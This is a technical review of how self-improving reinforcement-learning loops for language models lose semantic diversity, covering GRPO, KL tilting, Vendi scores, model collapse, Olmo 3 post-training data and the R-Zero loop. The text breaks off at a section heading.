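# Loss of semantic diversity in self-improving reinforcement-learning loops, and how far grounding preserves it

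## What a self-improving loop is, and how its semantic diversity is measured

A large language model first learns from text that people wrote. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In a self-improving loop, the model writes the tasks itself, attempts them, learns from the scores and starts again, often for hundreds of steps. This is appealing mainly because good tasks with reliable answers are slow and expensive for people to write. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, add the more speculative reason that a system that surpasses human ability may have little left to learn from human-written tasks.

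The problems that such loops generate can become more alike. A model that starts out writing geometry, probability and number theory problems may end up producing one kind of word problem with the names and numbers changed. Researchers call a large loss of variety like this diversity collapse. It is easy to miss because the model's scores may be rising at the same time and the wording can stay varied. Many attempted remedies bring in something from outside the model, such as documents, filters or the results of real tests, and the question is which of these preserve the range of ideas.

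### One round of the loop

The loop has two roles. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and often one set of weights plays both parts under different prompts. (Some papers call the proposer a Challenger, Generator or Environment Designer, and the solver a Reasoner or Reasoning Agent.)

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest versions of this loop. The only human input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer writes a question and the solver samples several answers to it. There is no answer key, so the most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that match it score 1 and the rest score 0. The proposer scores 1 if the answers partly agree. It scores 0 if they are all the same, which suggests the question was too easy, or all different, which suggests it was too hard. Both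 roles then update. In the arithmetic run, the proposer began with sums like 563 + 247 − 189 and by step 20 was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Accuracy on a separate test of three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%.

For the update, many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and then compares each output with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and compares outputs with their siblings. It samples a group of G outputs from the same prompt, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives output i the advantage

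Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of that output more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

If the solver gives four answers and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With three right and one wrong, each right answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Some training recipes discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

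The proposer's update can work the same way, with a group of proposed tasks in place of the answers and the proposer's reward in place of correctness. The formula uses only rewards, so it doesn't account for how similar the outputs are, which is one cause of the narrowing. If three of four proposed tasks are the same problem reworded, and all three earn the same reward, all three get the same advantage.

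GRPO restrains changes to the model in two ways. It clips the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, which limits how far a single update can go. It also adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from a reference model's. But in the iterative version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the reference model is reset to the current model at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits drift within an iteration and not over the whole run. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

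### Absolute Zero: a Python interpreter as the answer key

Majority voting is flawed because the majority can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by building every task from a Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns on that input. The solver sees part of the task and has to recover the rest: the output from the program and input (deduction), an input that would produce a given output (abduction), or the program from examples of what it does (induction).

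The run began from a single seed program, a function that returns its own input. To write a new deduction or abduction task, the proposer reads six of its own earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. Python then runs the proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden modules, or returns different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, Python records the output as the answer key. The solver then attempts the task, and Python checks the attempt.

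The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate estimated from eight attempts, except that it is 0 when s is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks the solver can still occasionally manage. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved half the time gets 0.5. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, which is not quite accurate. (R-Zero, another loop from 2025, gives the highest reward to tasks solved half the time.) The update is similar to GRPO, but compares each output with others of the same role and task type instead of others from the same prompt. It has no KL penalty.

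This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. When the team removed the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt, a 7-billion-parameter general model scored about 5 points lower in mathematics. They tentatively suggest that a loss of diversity caused the drop.

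They also logged two rough indicators of diversity during training, and both went up. One was the edit distance between a new program's syntax tree and those of the programs in the prompt. The other was how rare the program's answer was among all answers so far. This is evidence that a loop need not narrow on every measure, but it is weak evidence that the ideas in the programs became more diverse. The programs also grew more complex over training, and the syntax trees of longer, more complex programs tend to differ more even when the programs all exercise the same skill.

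### Measuring variety of meaning

Semantic diversity is the number of different meanings, skills or ideas that a set of outputs covers. The problems "A train covers 120 miles in 2 hours; find its speed" and "Maria types 300 words in 6 minutes; what is her rate?" share almost no words, but both are solved by dividing an amount by a time. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separates form diversity (wording) from content diversity (meaning). To test whether a measure responds to content, it used sets of responses written by crowd workers, in which the wording always varied but the content varied either a little or a lot.

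The oldest common measure, distinct-n, measures only wording. It is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts, divided by the total amount of text. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced it to study chatbots that repeated themselves word for word. On film dialogue, four stock replies such as "I don't know" made up 32% of the output. Counting phrases is fine for detecting that kind of repetition, but it is close to useless when a proposer keeps the same problem and changes only the nouns. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures based on content were more reliable than those based on wording.

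To measure diversity of content, researchers usually start from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The simplest measure is then the mean distance between all pairs of vectors, but this average can stay high even when a set contains many duplicates. Friedman and Dieng (2022) show this in *The Vendi Score* with several generators of molecules. One ranked near the top on average dissimilarity although it produced clusters of exact or near-exact copies, because most pairs were still unlike each other.

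Their alternative, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. For n items, build an n × n matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely unlike ones. Divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and always add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

with 0 log 0 taken as 0. The sum inside the brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. If all n items are unlike each other, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If all are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1.

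Now take a batch of 100 tasks that contains four problems, each written out in 25 different wordings. If the similarity function registers meaning only, K/n has four eigenvalues of 0.25 and 96 of zero. The entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. The batch holds about four effectively different items, and no amount of rewording changes that. (A score of 4 does not always mean four tidy groups. A hundred tasks that all partly overlap can reach it too.)

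Here are both measures on some invented batches of 100, with similarity 1 inside a group of paraphrases and 0 between groups:

| Batch of 100 tasks | Mean pairwise dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated tasks | 0.99 | 100 |
| 20 problems, 5 wordings each | 0.95 | 20 |
| 4 problems, 25 wordings each | 0.75 | 4 |
| 97 wordings of one problem, 3 unrelated tasks | 0.06 | 1.2 |

When the number of ideas falls from 100 to 20, a loss of four-fifths, the average changes by only 0.04. A plot of the average alone could therefore look nearly flat during most of a collapse.

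In the fourth row, four kinds of task are still present, but three are so rare that they barely affect the score. Whether such a batch should score 1.2 or nearer 4 depends on what the score is for. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of scores with an adjustable parameter called the order. Low orders give more weight to rare items, so the same batch scores about 3.3 at order 0.1. Very high orders respond mainly to duplicates.

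Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise gets a high Vendi score, so the score needs a measure of quality beside it, and that the score is only as good as its similarity function. For image captions, they compute similarity from overlapping word sequences, so the score measures wording rather than meaning. Vendi scores from different embedding models are not comparable, because each model gives different similarities. A score of 4 in one paper may describe a more varied set than a score of 10 in another.

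Researchers can also use a second language model to judge whether two tasks are duplicates, then count the duplicates or the tasks left after removing them. This method can identify the train and typist tasks as the same problem, where an embedding might separate them because one is about transport and the other about office work. But the counts will be very different depending on whether researchers ask the model if two tasks are the same problem or if they use the same skill. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how similar two tasks are, so a hundred tasks about train timetables may contain no duplicates and still be a very narrow set.

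Entropy is also used on its own, in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is entropy over categories, −Σ p log p, where p is each topic's share of the tasks. It requires a list of categories and misses any narrowing within them. Ecologists call its exponential the effective number of species, and the Vendi score generalises this number to cases where no such list exists. In reinforcement-learning papers, "entropy" more often means token entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next word or word fragment. Developers like it because it takes almost no extra work to record. But a model can spread its probability over twenty phrasings of the same question, so token entropy can stay high while the range of ideas shrinks. It can also be low in a model that writes one predictable task for each of a hundred very different prompts.

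### Three things called grounding

Zhao and colleagues reasonably describe their loop as grounded, but papers use that word for outside signals that enter the loop at three different points and have different functions.

Input grounding gives the proposer outside material to write from, such as a document, an image or some human-written examples. Absolute Zero has no input grounding because its proposer reads only its own earlier tasks, though the paper mentions adding privileged information to the prompt as future work. An admission gate decides which tasks enter training. In Absolute Zero, Python acts as a gate by checking for crashes, forbidden modules and inconsistent outputs. A grounded reward is a score computed from something outside the model. Python supplies this too, by working out the true answers.

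The majority vote that Chen and colleagues use is an intrinsic reward, the opposite of a grounded one, because it is computed from the model's own outputs. Their arithmetic loop takes in nothing from outside except the name of a topic, so it is in effect a closed loop. Their coding version falls between grounded and intrinsic. A computer runs the unit tests, but the proposer wrote them, so a pass shows that one output of the model satisfies another. Existing classifications don't help much here because they tend to cover only rewards. For instance, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) divides rewards into model-based, rule-based and self-reward, but doesn't classify loops by what the proposer reads or which tasks are kept.

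If a proposer writes the same sorting exercise a hundred times with different variable names, every copy runs, so Python's gate admits them all. Python also computes every answer correctly, so the reward is fully grounded, yet the semantic diversity of the batch is about 1. Adding a duplicate test to the gate would help, but a gate can only remove tasks, not supply missing topics. Input grounding gives the proposer new subject matter, but only measurement can show whether the proposer uses it or keeps writing the same exercise about each new document.

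### Model collapse and falling accuracy

Diversity collapse is easy to confuse with model collapse, a term from supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate its training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. They used no reward and did not select the better outputs.

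The damage comes mostly from sampling. If a certain kind of sentence has a probability below 1 in M, and the next model learns from M samples, the sentence appears less than once on average. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. In their simplest mathematical case, the process always ends with one output repeated forever. However, keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation left only minor degradation, and *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse.

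Reinforcement learning adds a second cause of diversity loss. Sampling can still lose rare cases, but training also shifts probability toward tasks that receive more reward, so a kind of task that was common at the start can dwindle simply because it receives less reward than others.

Papers on model collapse disagree about what collapses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some about rising error and others about shrinking variety. To show how these differ, they fit a bell curve to some data, draw new data from the curve, fit again, and repeat. The curve keeps narrowing, and its distance from the truth grows without limit, but the distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because the curve narrows. Schaeffer and colleagues think developers can readily avoid several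 of the catastrophic scenarios, and they name diversity collapse as a problem that is already here.

Losing diversity is also different from losing accuracy. A solver that practises one kind of problem may score higher on a benchmark full of similar problems while losing diversity. When Friedman and Dieng tested a captioning method with an adjustable penalty for similar captions, raising the penalty made the captions more diverse but lowered their quality score. Benchmark results alone therefore don't show whether a system has stayed diverse, and a high diversity score on its own may reflect noise.

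## Why repeated reinforcement learning on self-generated data narrows the output

Reinforcement learning is meant to narrow a model's output to some extent. A model that used to give nine wrong answers for every right one should stop giving the wrong ones. But the same process also makes tasks and ideas rarer when they receive only slightly less reward than others, and sometimes when they are just as good.

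### How a small difference in reward compounds

Suppose developers train a model to maximise its average reward minus a KL penalty of weight β:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over outputs y, R(y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. To find the best π, treat the probability of each output as a separate variable, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative for every output is zero:

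R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Apart from the reward and the logarithm, every term is the same for all outputs and affects only the overall scaling. So the best distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Under this standard result, known as exponential tilting, the odds between any two outputs are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this multiplier becomes extreme at settings developers use. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³, so a model that lost its variety would be solving its training problem correctly.

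In a self-improving loop, the tilt can happen again and again. If each round takes the last round's model as its reference, as in the iterative version of GRPO, then the second round multiplies π₀ exp(R/β) by another exp(R/β), and after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(T × R(y)/β)

So T rounds with a penalty of β end up in the same place as one round with a penalty of β/T.

In this example, a proposer starts out writing half geometry problems and half rate problems (speeds, typing, filling baths). Rate problems receive 0.1 more reward on average, and β is 0.1. The effective number of kinds below is the Vendi score, with problems of the same kind counted as identical.

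| Rounds | Odds of rate to geometry | Share of geometry | Effective number of kinds | Chance of any geometry in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.00 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% | 1.79 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 4.7% | 1.21 | 99% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.7% | 1.04 | 49% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

If the reference had stayed at the original model throughout, the odds would have stopped at 2.7.

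The table assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that the rewards never change. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the narrowing should be slower. A proposer's rewards also change as the solver improves. The exponent is then the sum of the rewards from all rounds, divided by β, and geometry could recover if its reward rose. The formula does not apply to Absolute Zero, which has no KL penalty. Without that penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever has the highest reward.

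The formula depends on the size of the reward, not its source, so a reward gap of 0.1 has the same effect whether it was computed by a Python interpreter or by the model's own majority vote. Grounding can therefore make the reward more accurate without weakening the tilt. A loop with an intrinsic reward may drift toward tasks on which the model's answers agree, and one that runs real experiments may drift toward ideas that are easy to get working.

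### When all correct outputs earn the same

Many reinforcement-learning systems use a binary reward, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. All correct outputs earn the same reward, so maximizing it neither favors one correct output over another nor requires the model to keep producing both. As Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a model that always gives one correct answer earns the same average reward, 1, as a model that spreads its outputs over a thousand correct answers.

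A KL penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks toward zero, the best distribution approaches the reference model with its incorrect outputs removed and its correct ones scaled up in proportion. In one small example, a reference model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and divides the remaining 0.50 between two incorrect ones. In the limit, the correct outputs have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. This is about as much variety as one could hope to keep under this objective, but it also keeps all the biases of the starting model. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly point out that if two outputs earn the same reward, no choice of β will raise the probability of the rarer one relative to the more common one.

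A real model may not reach that limit, though. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but producing thousands of them in the right proportions requires it to coordinate its choices at every word. Dymetman therefore predicts, without proving it, that when a model can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β will push it toward a few correct outputs that it can produce reliably.

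His illustration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. He trained a model that chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when generating the last. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% was 000 alone.

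The step from three sequences to one needs another explanation. A model that divides its output among 000, 111 and 222 is just as correct as one that only writes 000, and it is closer to the reference model, so it scores higher on the objective. Training probably got stuck before reaching this more varied solution. Dymetman found a similar problem in a model that could represent the ideal distribution. At small β, training from the reference model still collapsed, but starting from a model trained with a larger β greatly reduced the problem.

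### How equally good outputs drift apart

Training also works from samples, and common outputs are sampled more often. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection bias. In the paper's model of training, a verifier checks a batch of outputs from the base model and gives the correct ones a reward of 1. Every other output has an estimated reward of 0, so training treats a correct output that wasn't sampled like an incorrect one. In a batch of eight, an output with a probability of 20% has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, while an output with a probability of 2% has a 15% chance.

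Under reinforcement bias, each correct output gains probability in proportion to what it already had, even if the verifier finds all of them. This widens the gaps between correct outputs but, unlike selection bias, doesn't change their relative proportions. If outputs at 20% and 2% both double, the gap between them grows from 18 points to 36, but the odds are still ten to one.

Over many updates, these accidents can add up to a complete collapse. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove this for a model with several equally good actions and one bad action. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, both a slightly simplified GRPO and the older method REINFORCE end up choosing a single good action with probability 1, because a good action that happens to be sampled becomes more likely to be sampled again. They also prove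 that under REINFORCE with a KL penalty, the good actions settle in their original proportions. The penalty prevents the collapse, but it can't add variety that the starting model lacked.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that equally good outcomes separate even without any sampling noise. They give each outcome its own adjustable score, convert the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, and follow the exact gradient of the average reward. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

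d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average. The probabilities are there because changing the score of an outcome that occurs often has more effect on the average reward.

Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 40%, another has 20%, and the other 40% of answers are wrong. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, so the more common one pulls further ahead at a rate of 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.08. Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting growth as exponential, but this is too strong when rewards are binary, because the advantage of a correct answer then equals the failure rate. When only 5% of answers are wrong, the advantage is 0.05 and the drift is much slower.

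Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, get a different answer for GRPO. They assume that an output's probability grows at a rate set by its score minus the average score, which is how biologists model competing species. The log odds between two outputs then change by the difference in their scores, without the extra factor of probability. They derive three kinds of behaviour among correct solutions:

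- STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, has a winner-takes-all dynamic. The log odds change at the rate (pₐ − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of a correct solution. Any early lead grows, and the effect doesn't fade as the model improves.
- GRPO gives correct solutions equal scores, so their odds stay where they are. Nothing protects them, however, and random differences between batches can gradually push some of them out. The mathematics is the same as for neutral genes, which can vanish from a small population by chance.
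- Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of outputs in which one is preferred to the other. Here the log odds move toward zero, so the preferred solutions become equally likely.

The two analyses of GRPO disagree because they make different assumptions about how a training step changes probabilities. Neither describes a real language model very well, because both let the probability of each output change independently. A real model uses the same weights for all outputs, so an update to one solution changes the probabilities of thousands of others. I would therefore trust the direction of change they predict more than the speed.

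The diagnosis and the tilting formula both suggest rewarding rare correct outputs slightly more. Gai and colleagues subtract γ log π_base(y) from the reward of each correct output, where γ sets the size of the bonus. Under the tilting formula, each correct output then has a probability proportional to π_base(y) raised to the power 1 − γ/β. If the odds between two correct outputs start at ten to one, they stay there with γ = 0, fall to about three to one with γ at half of β, and become even with γ = β. Incorrect outputs get no bonus, since there is no reason to reward unusual mistakes. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method improved accuracy on both single and repeated attempts, by up to 6.7%. The accompanying theorem is harder to rely on because its inequality for diversity, as printed, points the wrong way. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a similar correction that makes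 all outputs above a quality threshold equally likely.

These corrections work on individual outputs rather than their meanings, so they can leave semantic diversity low. If a model can phrase one correct idea in 1,000 ways and another in 10, making every phrasing equally likely gives the first idea 99% of the output. The equalising effect of DPO has the same limitation. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. In a simple grid world, this recovered all four of the best regions, whereas GRPO had settled on one. This method addresses the problem more directly, but somebody still has to decide when two outputs count as the same outcome.

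### What ordinary post-training shows

Most of the evidence on real language models comes from post-training on problems that the model didn't write. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction ρ of its attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

If a model solves each of two test problems 40% of the time, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@16 is above 99.9%. Suppose that after more training it always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 50%, but its pass@16 falls to 50% because all sixteen attempts at each problem are now the same.

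Dang and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned small models on school mathematics. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and found that the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic steps and the meanings of the texts all became less varied. Success rates on individual problems also clustered near 0 and 1, as in the imaginary test. The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader set of reasoning problems, where pass@k kept rising but more slowly.

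This damage came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked at the stages separately, using the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open family of models. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and measured the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

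| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On these numbers, reinforcement learning seems to account for only a small part of the lost diversity. The largest loss came when the Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. The Instruct model started from that narrowed checkpoint, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and typically regained about 40% of the lost diversity. This is encouraging for efforts to preserve diversity with outside material, but Karouzos and colleagues compared existing models and didn't vary the data in a controlled experiment.

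The 93% for RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages, is only weakly reassuring, because models that have barely improved on a task have had little opportunity to narrow on it. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61% of single attempts right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Where reinforcement learning did have a strong effect, it could greatly reduce diversity. On the same benchmark, that stage alone removed from Instruct an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. The DPO result also seems to conflict with the prediction that DPO evens out the preferred solutions, though a model could even out its phrasings and still lose ideas.

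Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one coding benchmark, about 60% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. Wording often became more varied even as meaning narrowed. In story writing, the Think model's vocabulary became much more varied than the base model's, while the distance between the meanings of its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

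### Diverse demonstrations and a narrow student

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found that self-distillation can reduce diversity even when the training data is diverse. In self-distillation, a student model learns from a teacher that is a slowly updated copy of itself. The student attempts a problem, while the teacher has a correct solution in its prompt. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word.

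On science questions, self-distillation did better than GRPO on single attempts but gained less from repeated attempts. With Olmo 3 as the starting model, self-distillation had an average pass@1 of 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for GRPO, but its pass@16 was 75.5%, compared with 84.0% for GRPO.

The team then built a task to measure semantic diversity directly. The model has to find a path through a graph in which each branch belongs to one concept, such as birds or fruits. Several branches lead to a correct endpoint, and some are short and easy while others are long. The team counted the number of different concepts in 64 attempts. Self-distillation had the lowest diversity of the methods they tried, and it failed almost completely on a harder set of graphs that required the less obvious routes.

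At first, the solutions in the teacher's prompt came from the student, so the team replaced them with correct solutions from other models, in several sets that ranged from narrow to very diverse. However diverse these solutions were, the students still solved the ordinary graphs well and used few concepts.

Their theory explains part of this. For a teacher that stays fixed at the base model π₀, they prove that the best student is

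π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( E[log(π₀(y | d)/π₀(y))] / (1 + β) )

where d is a demonstration and the average is over all the demonstrations. The logarithm measures how much more likely output y becomes when the teacher has d in its prompt. This takes the place of the reward in the tilting formula, and unlike a binary reward it can differ between two correct solutions. A solution that resembles many demonstrations gains more than an equally correct one that resembles few.

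Suppose 70% of the demonstrations use birds and 30% use fruits, and the teacher assigns 99% probability to whichever concept is in its prompt. With β = 0, the student chooses birds 86% of the time, because the formula averages the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give about 70%. If that student supplied the demonstrations for another round, the next student would choose birds more than 96% of the time.

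The same formula would preserve an exact fifty-fifty split, so it doesn't by itself explain why even the most diverse demonstrations failed. The proof also leaves out the real teacher's changes during training, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest add further bias. The result doesn't test input grounding in the sense used here, because the student never read the demonstrations when it wrote its own solutions. They affected it only through the training signal, which can favour a few kinds of output even when it comes from diverse material.

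### When the narrowed model writes the next round's data

In ordinary post-training, people choose the problems, so a solver that has become narrow still trains on geometry if the dataset includes it. In a self-improving loop, a narrow proposer stops generating geometry problems, the solver stops training on them, and no reward can bring them back if they never appear. In the example at the start of this section, about half of all 100-task batches contain no geometry by round five. Selection bias then narrows the range of tasks further.

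Many proposers are rewarded more for tasks that the solver sometimes fails, which can counteract the narrowing. Once the solver has mastered rate problems, geometry problems may be rewarded more. But this helps only if the proposer still writes some geometry problems. It can also keep its reward high without any new ideas, by making the rate problems longer or their numbers harder to work with.

The closest evidence in these studies comes from training already narrowed models on their own attempts. When Dang and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning from their most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, pass@1 improved slowly because the model's attempts varied too little. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), a workshop paper from the same group, reports that pass@k didn't recover with either reinforcement learning or self-improvement. Neither result shows the compounding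 over many rounds that the formula predicts, since the problems came from a fixed dataset.

Dang and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost pass@k by averaging the weights of the late checkpoint with those of an early one, which also raised pass@1. Reinforcement learning from the averaged model then reached higher accuracy with less data. The early checkpoint still had the variety that later training had removed, so a loop that keeps only its latest model can't recover variety this way.

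## R-Zero: a closed loop whose questions grow alike

The formulas above predict that a loop will narrow when it trains on its own questions, but not how quickly this happens in a real system. The best-documented case is R-Zero, a loop for mathematics. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported the loop's early gains and eventual decline. Two later papers, one with some of the same authors, reran the loop and measured what happened to its questions.

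R-Zero has no documents, human examples or Python interpreter. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same base model and train separately. The proposer always gets the same prompt, which asks for a new competition problem from any field of mathematics, hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it.

### The reward for one question

The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the question earns an uncertainty reward of

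r_unc = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when they all do. If all ten answers differ, p̂ is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

To discourage repeats, Huang and colleagues compare every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A clustering algorithm then groups questions whose average distance, 1 − BLEU, is below 0.5. In a batch of B questions, each member of a cluster of size |C| has a penalty of

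r_rep = |C|/B

and the final reward is max(0, r_unc − r_rep).

Suppose six of the ten answers to a question agree, and the question belongs to a cluster of 16 in a batch of 128. Its uncertainty reward is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, its penalty is 16/128 = 0.125, and its final reward is 0.675. If the proposer reworded the question enough to put it in a cluster of its own, the penalty would fall to 1/128 and the reward would rise to about 0.792, the same as for a completely new idea with the same split of answers.

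Papers scale the uncertainty reward differently. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses min(p̂, 1 − p̂), which is half the original reward, so the question above would earn 0.4 − 0.125 = 0.275. An even split still earns the highest uncertainty reward, but the same penalty is twice as large relative to that reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original scale.

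The proposer trains on these rewards with GRPO for five steps. The KL term in the paper's formula penalizes divergence from the model that generated the current batch, so, as in iterative GRPO, it doesn't keep the proposer close to the original model.

The updated proposer then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. An admission gate keeps the questions for which three to seven answers match the majority answer. This removes very easy questions and some badly posed ones, but the gate relies entirely on the solver's own answers. The solver then trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps, scoring 1 when it matches the majority answer and 0 when it doesn't, before the next iteration begins.

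### Three good iterations, then a fall

The first iteration raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 48.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. According to the *R-Zero* project page, training the solver on questions from an untrained proposer raised the score only to 44.4, so most of the early gain came from training the proposer.

Huang and colleagues also checked the majority answers against those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini:

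| Iteration | Mathematics average | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42% |

The two judges differ by 14 points in the third iteration, so the exact error rate is uncertain, but both judges' figures fall steadily. One reason is that the questions became harder: the solver from the first iteration got 59% of that iteration's questions right, but only 47% of the third's. Another is that the proposer gets the most reward when the vote is close, and a narrow majority is more likely to be wrong than a large one.

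Some questions have no correct answer. Li and colleagues reproduce one from a first iteration that asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The solver may well give conflicting answers to such a question, which would earn the proposer a high reward.

The decline continued when Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for longer. Between the third and fifth iterations, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 42.9, almost to its starting score. An 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 54.7 to 53.1, keeping most of its gain. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that larger models began to decline later; a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one iteration.

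### Fewer phrases, then longer questions

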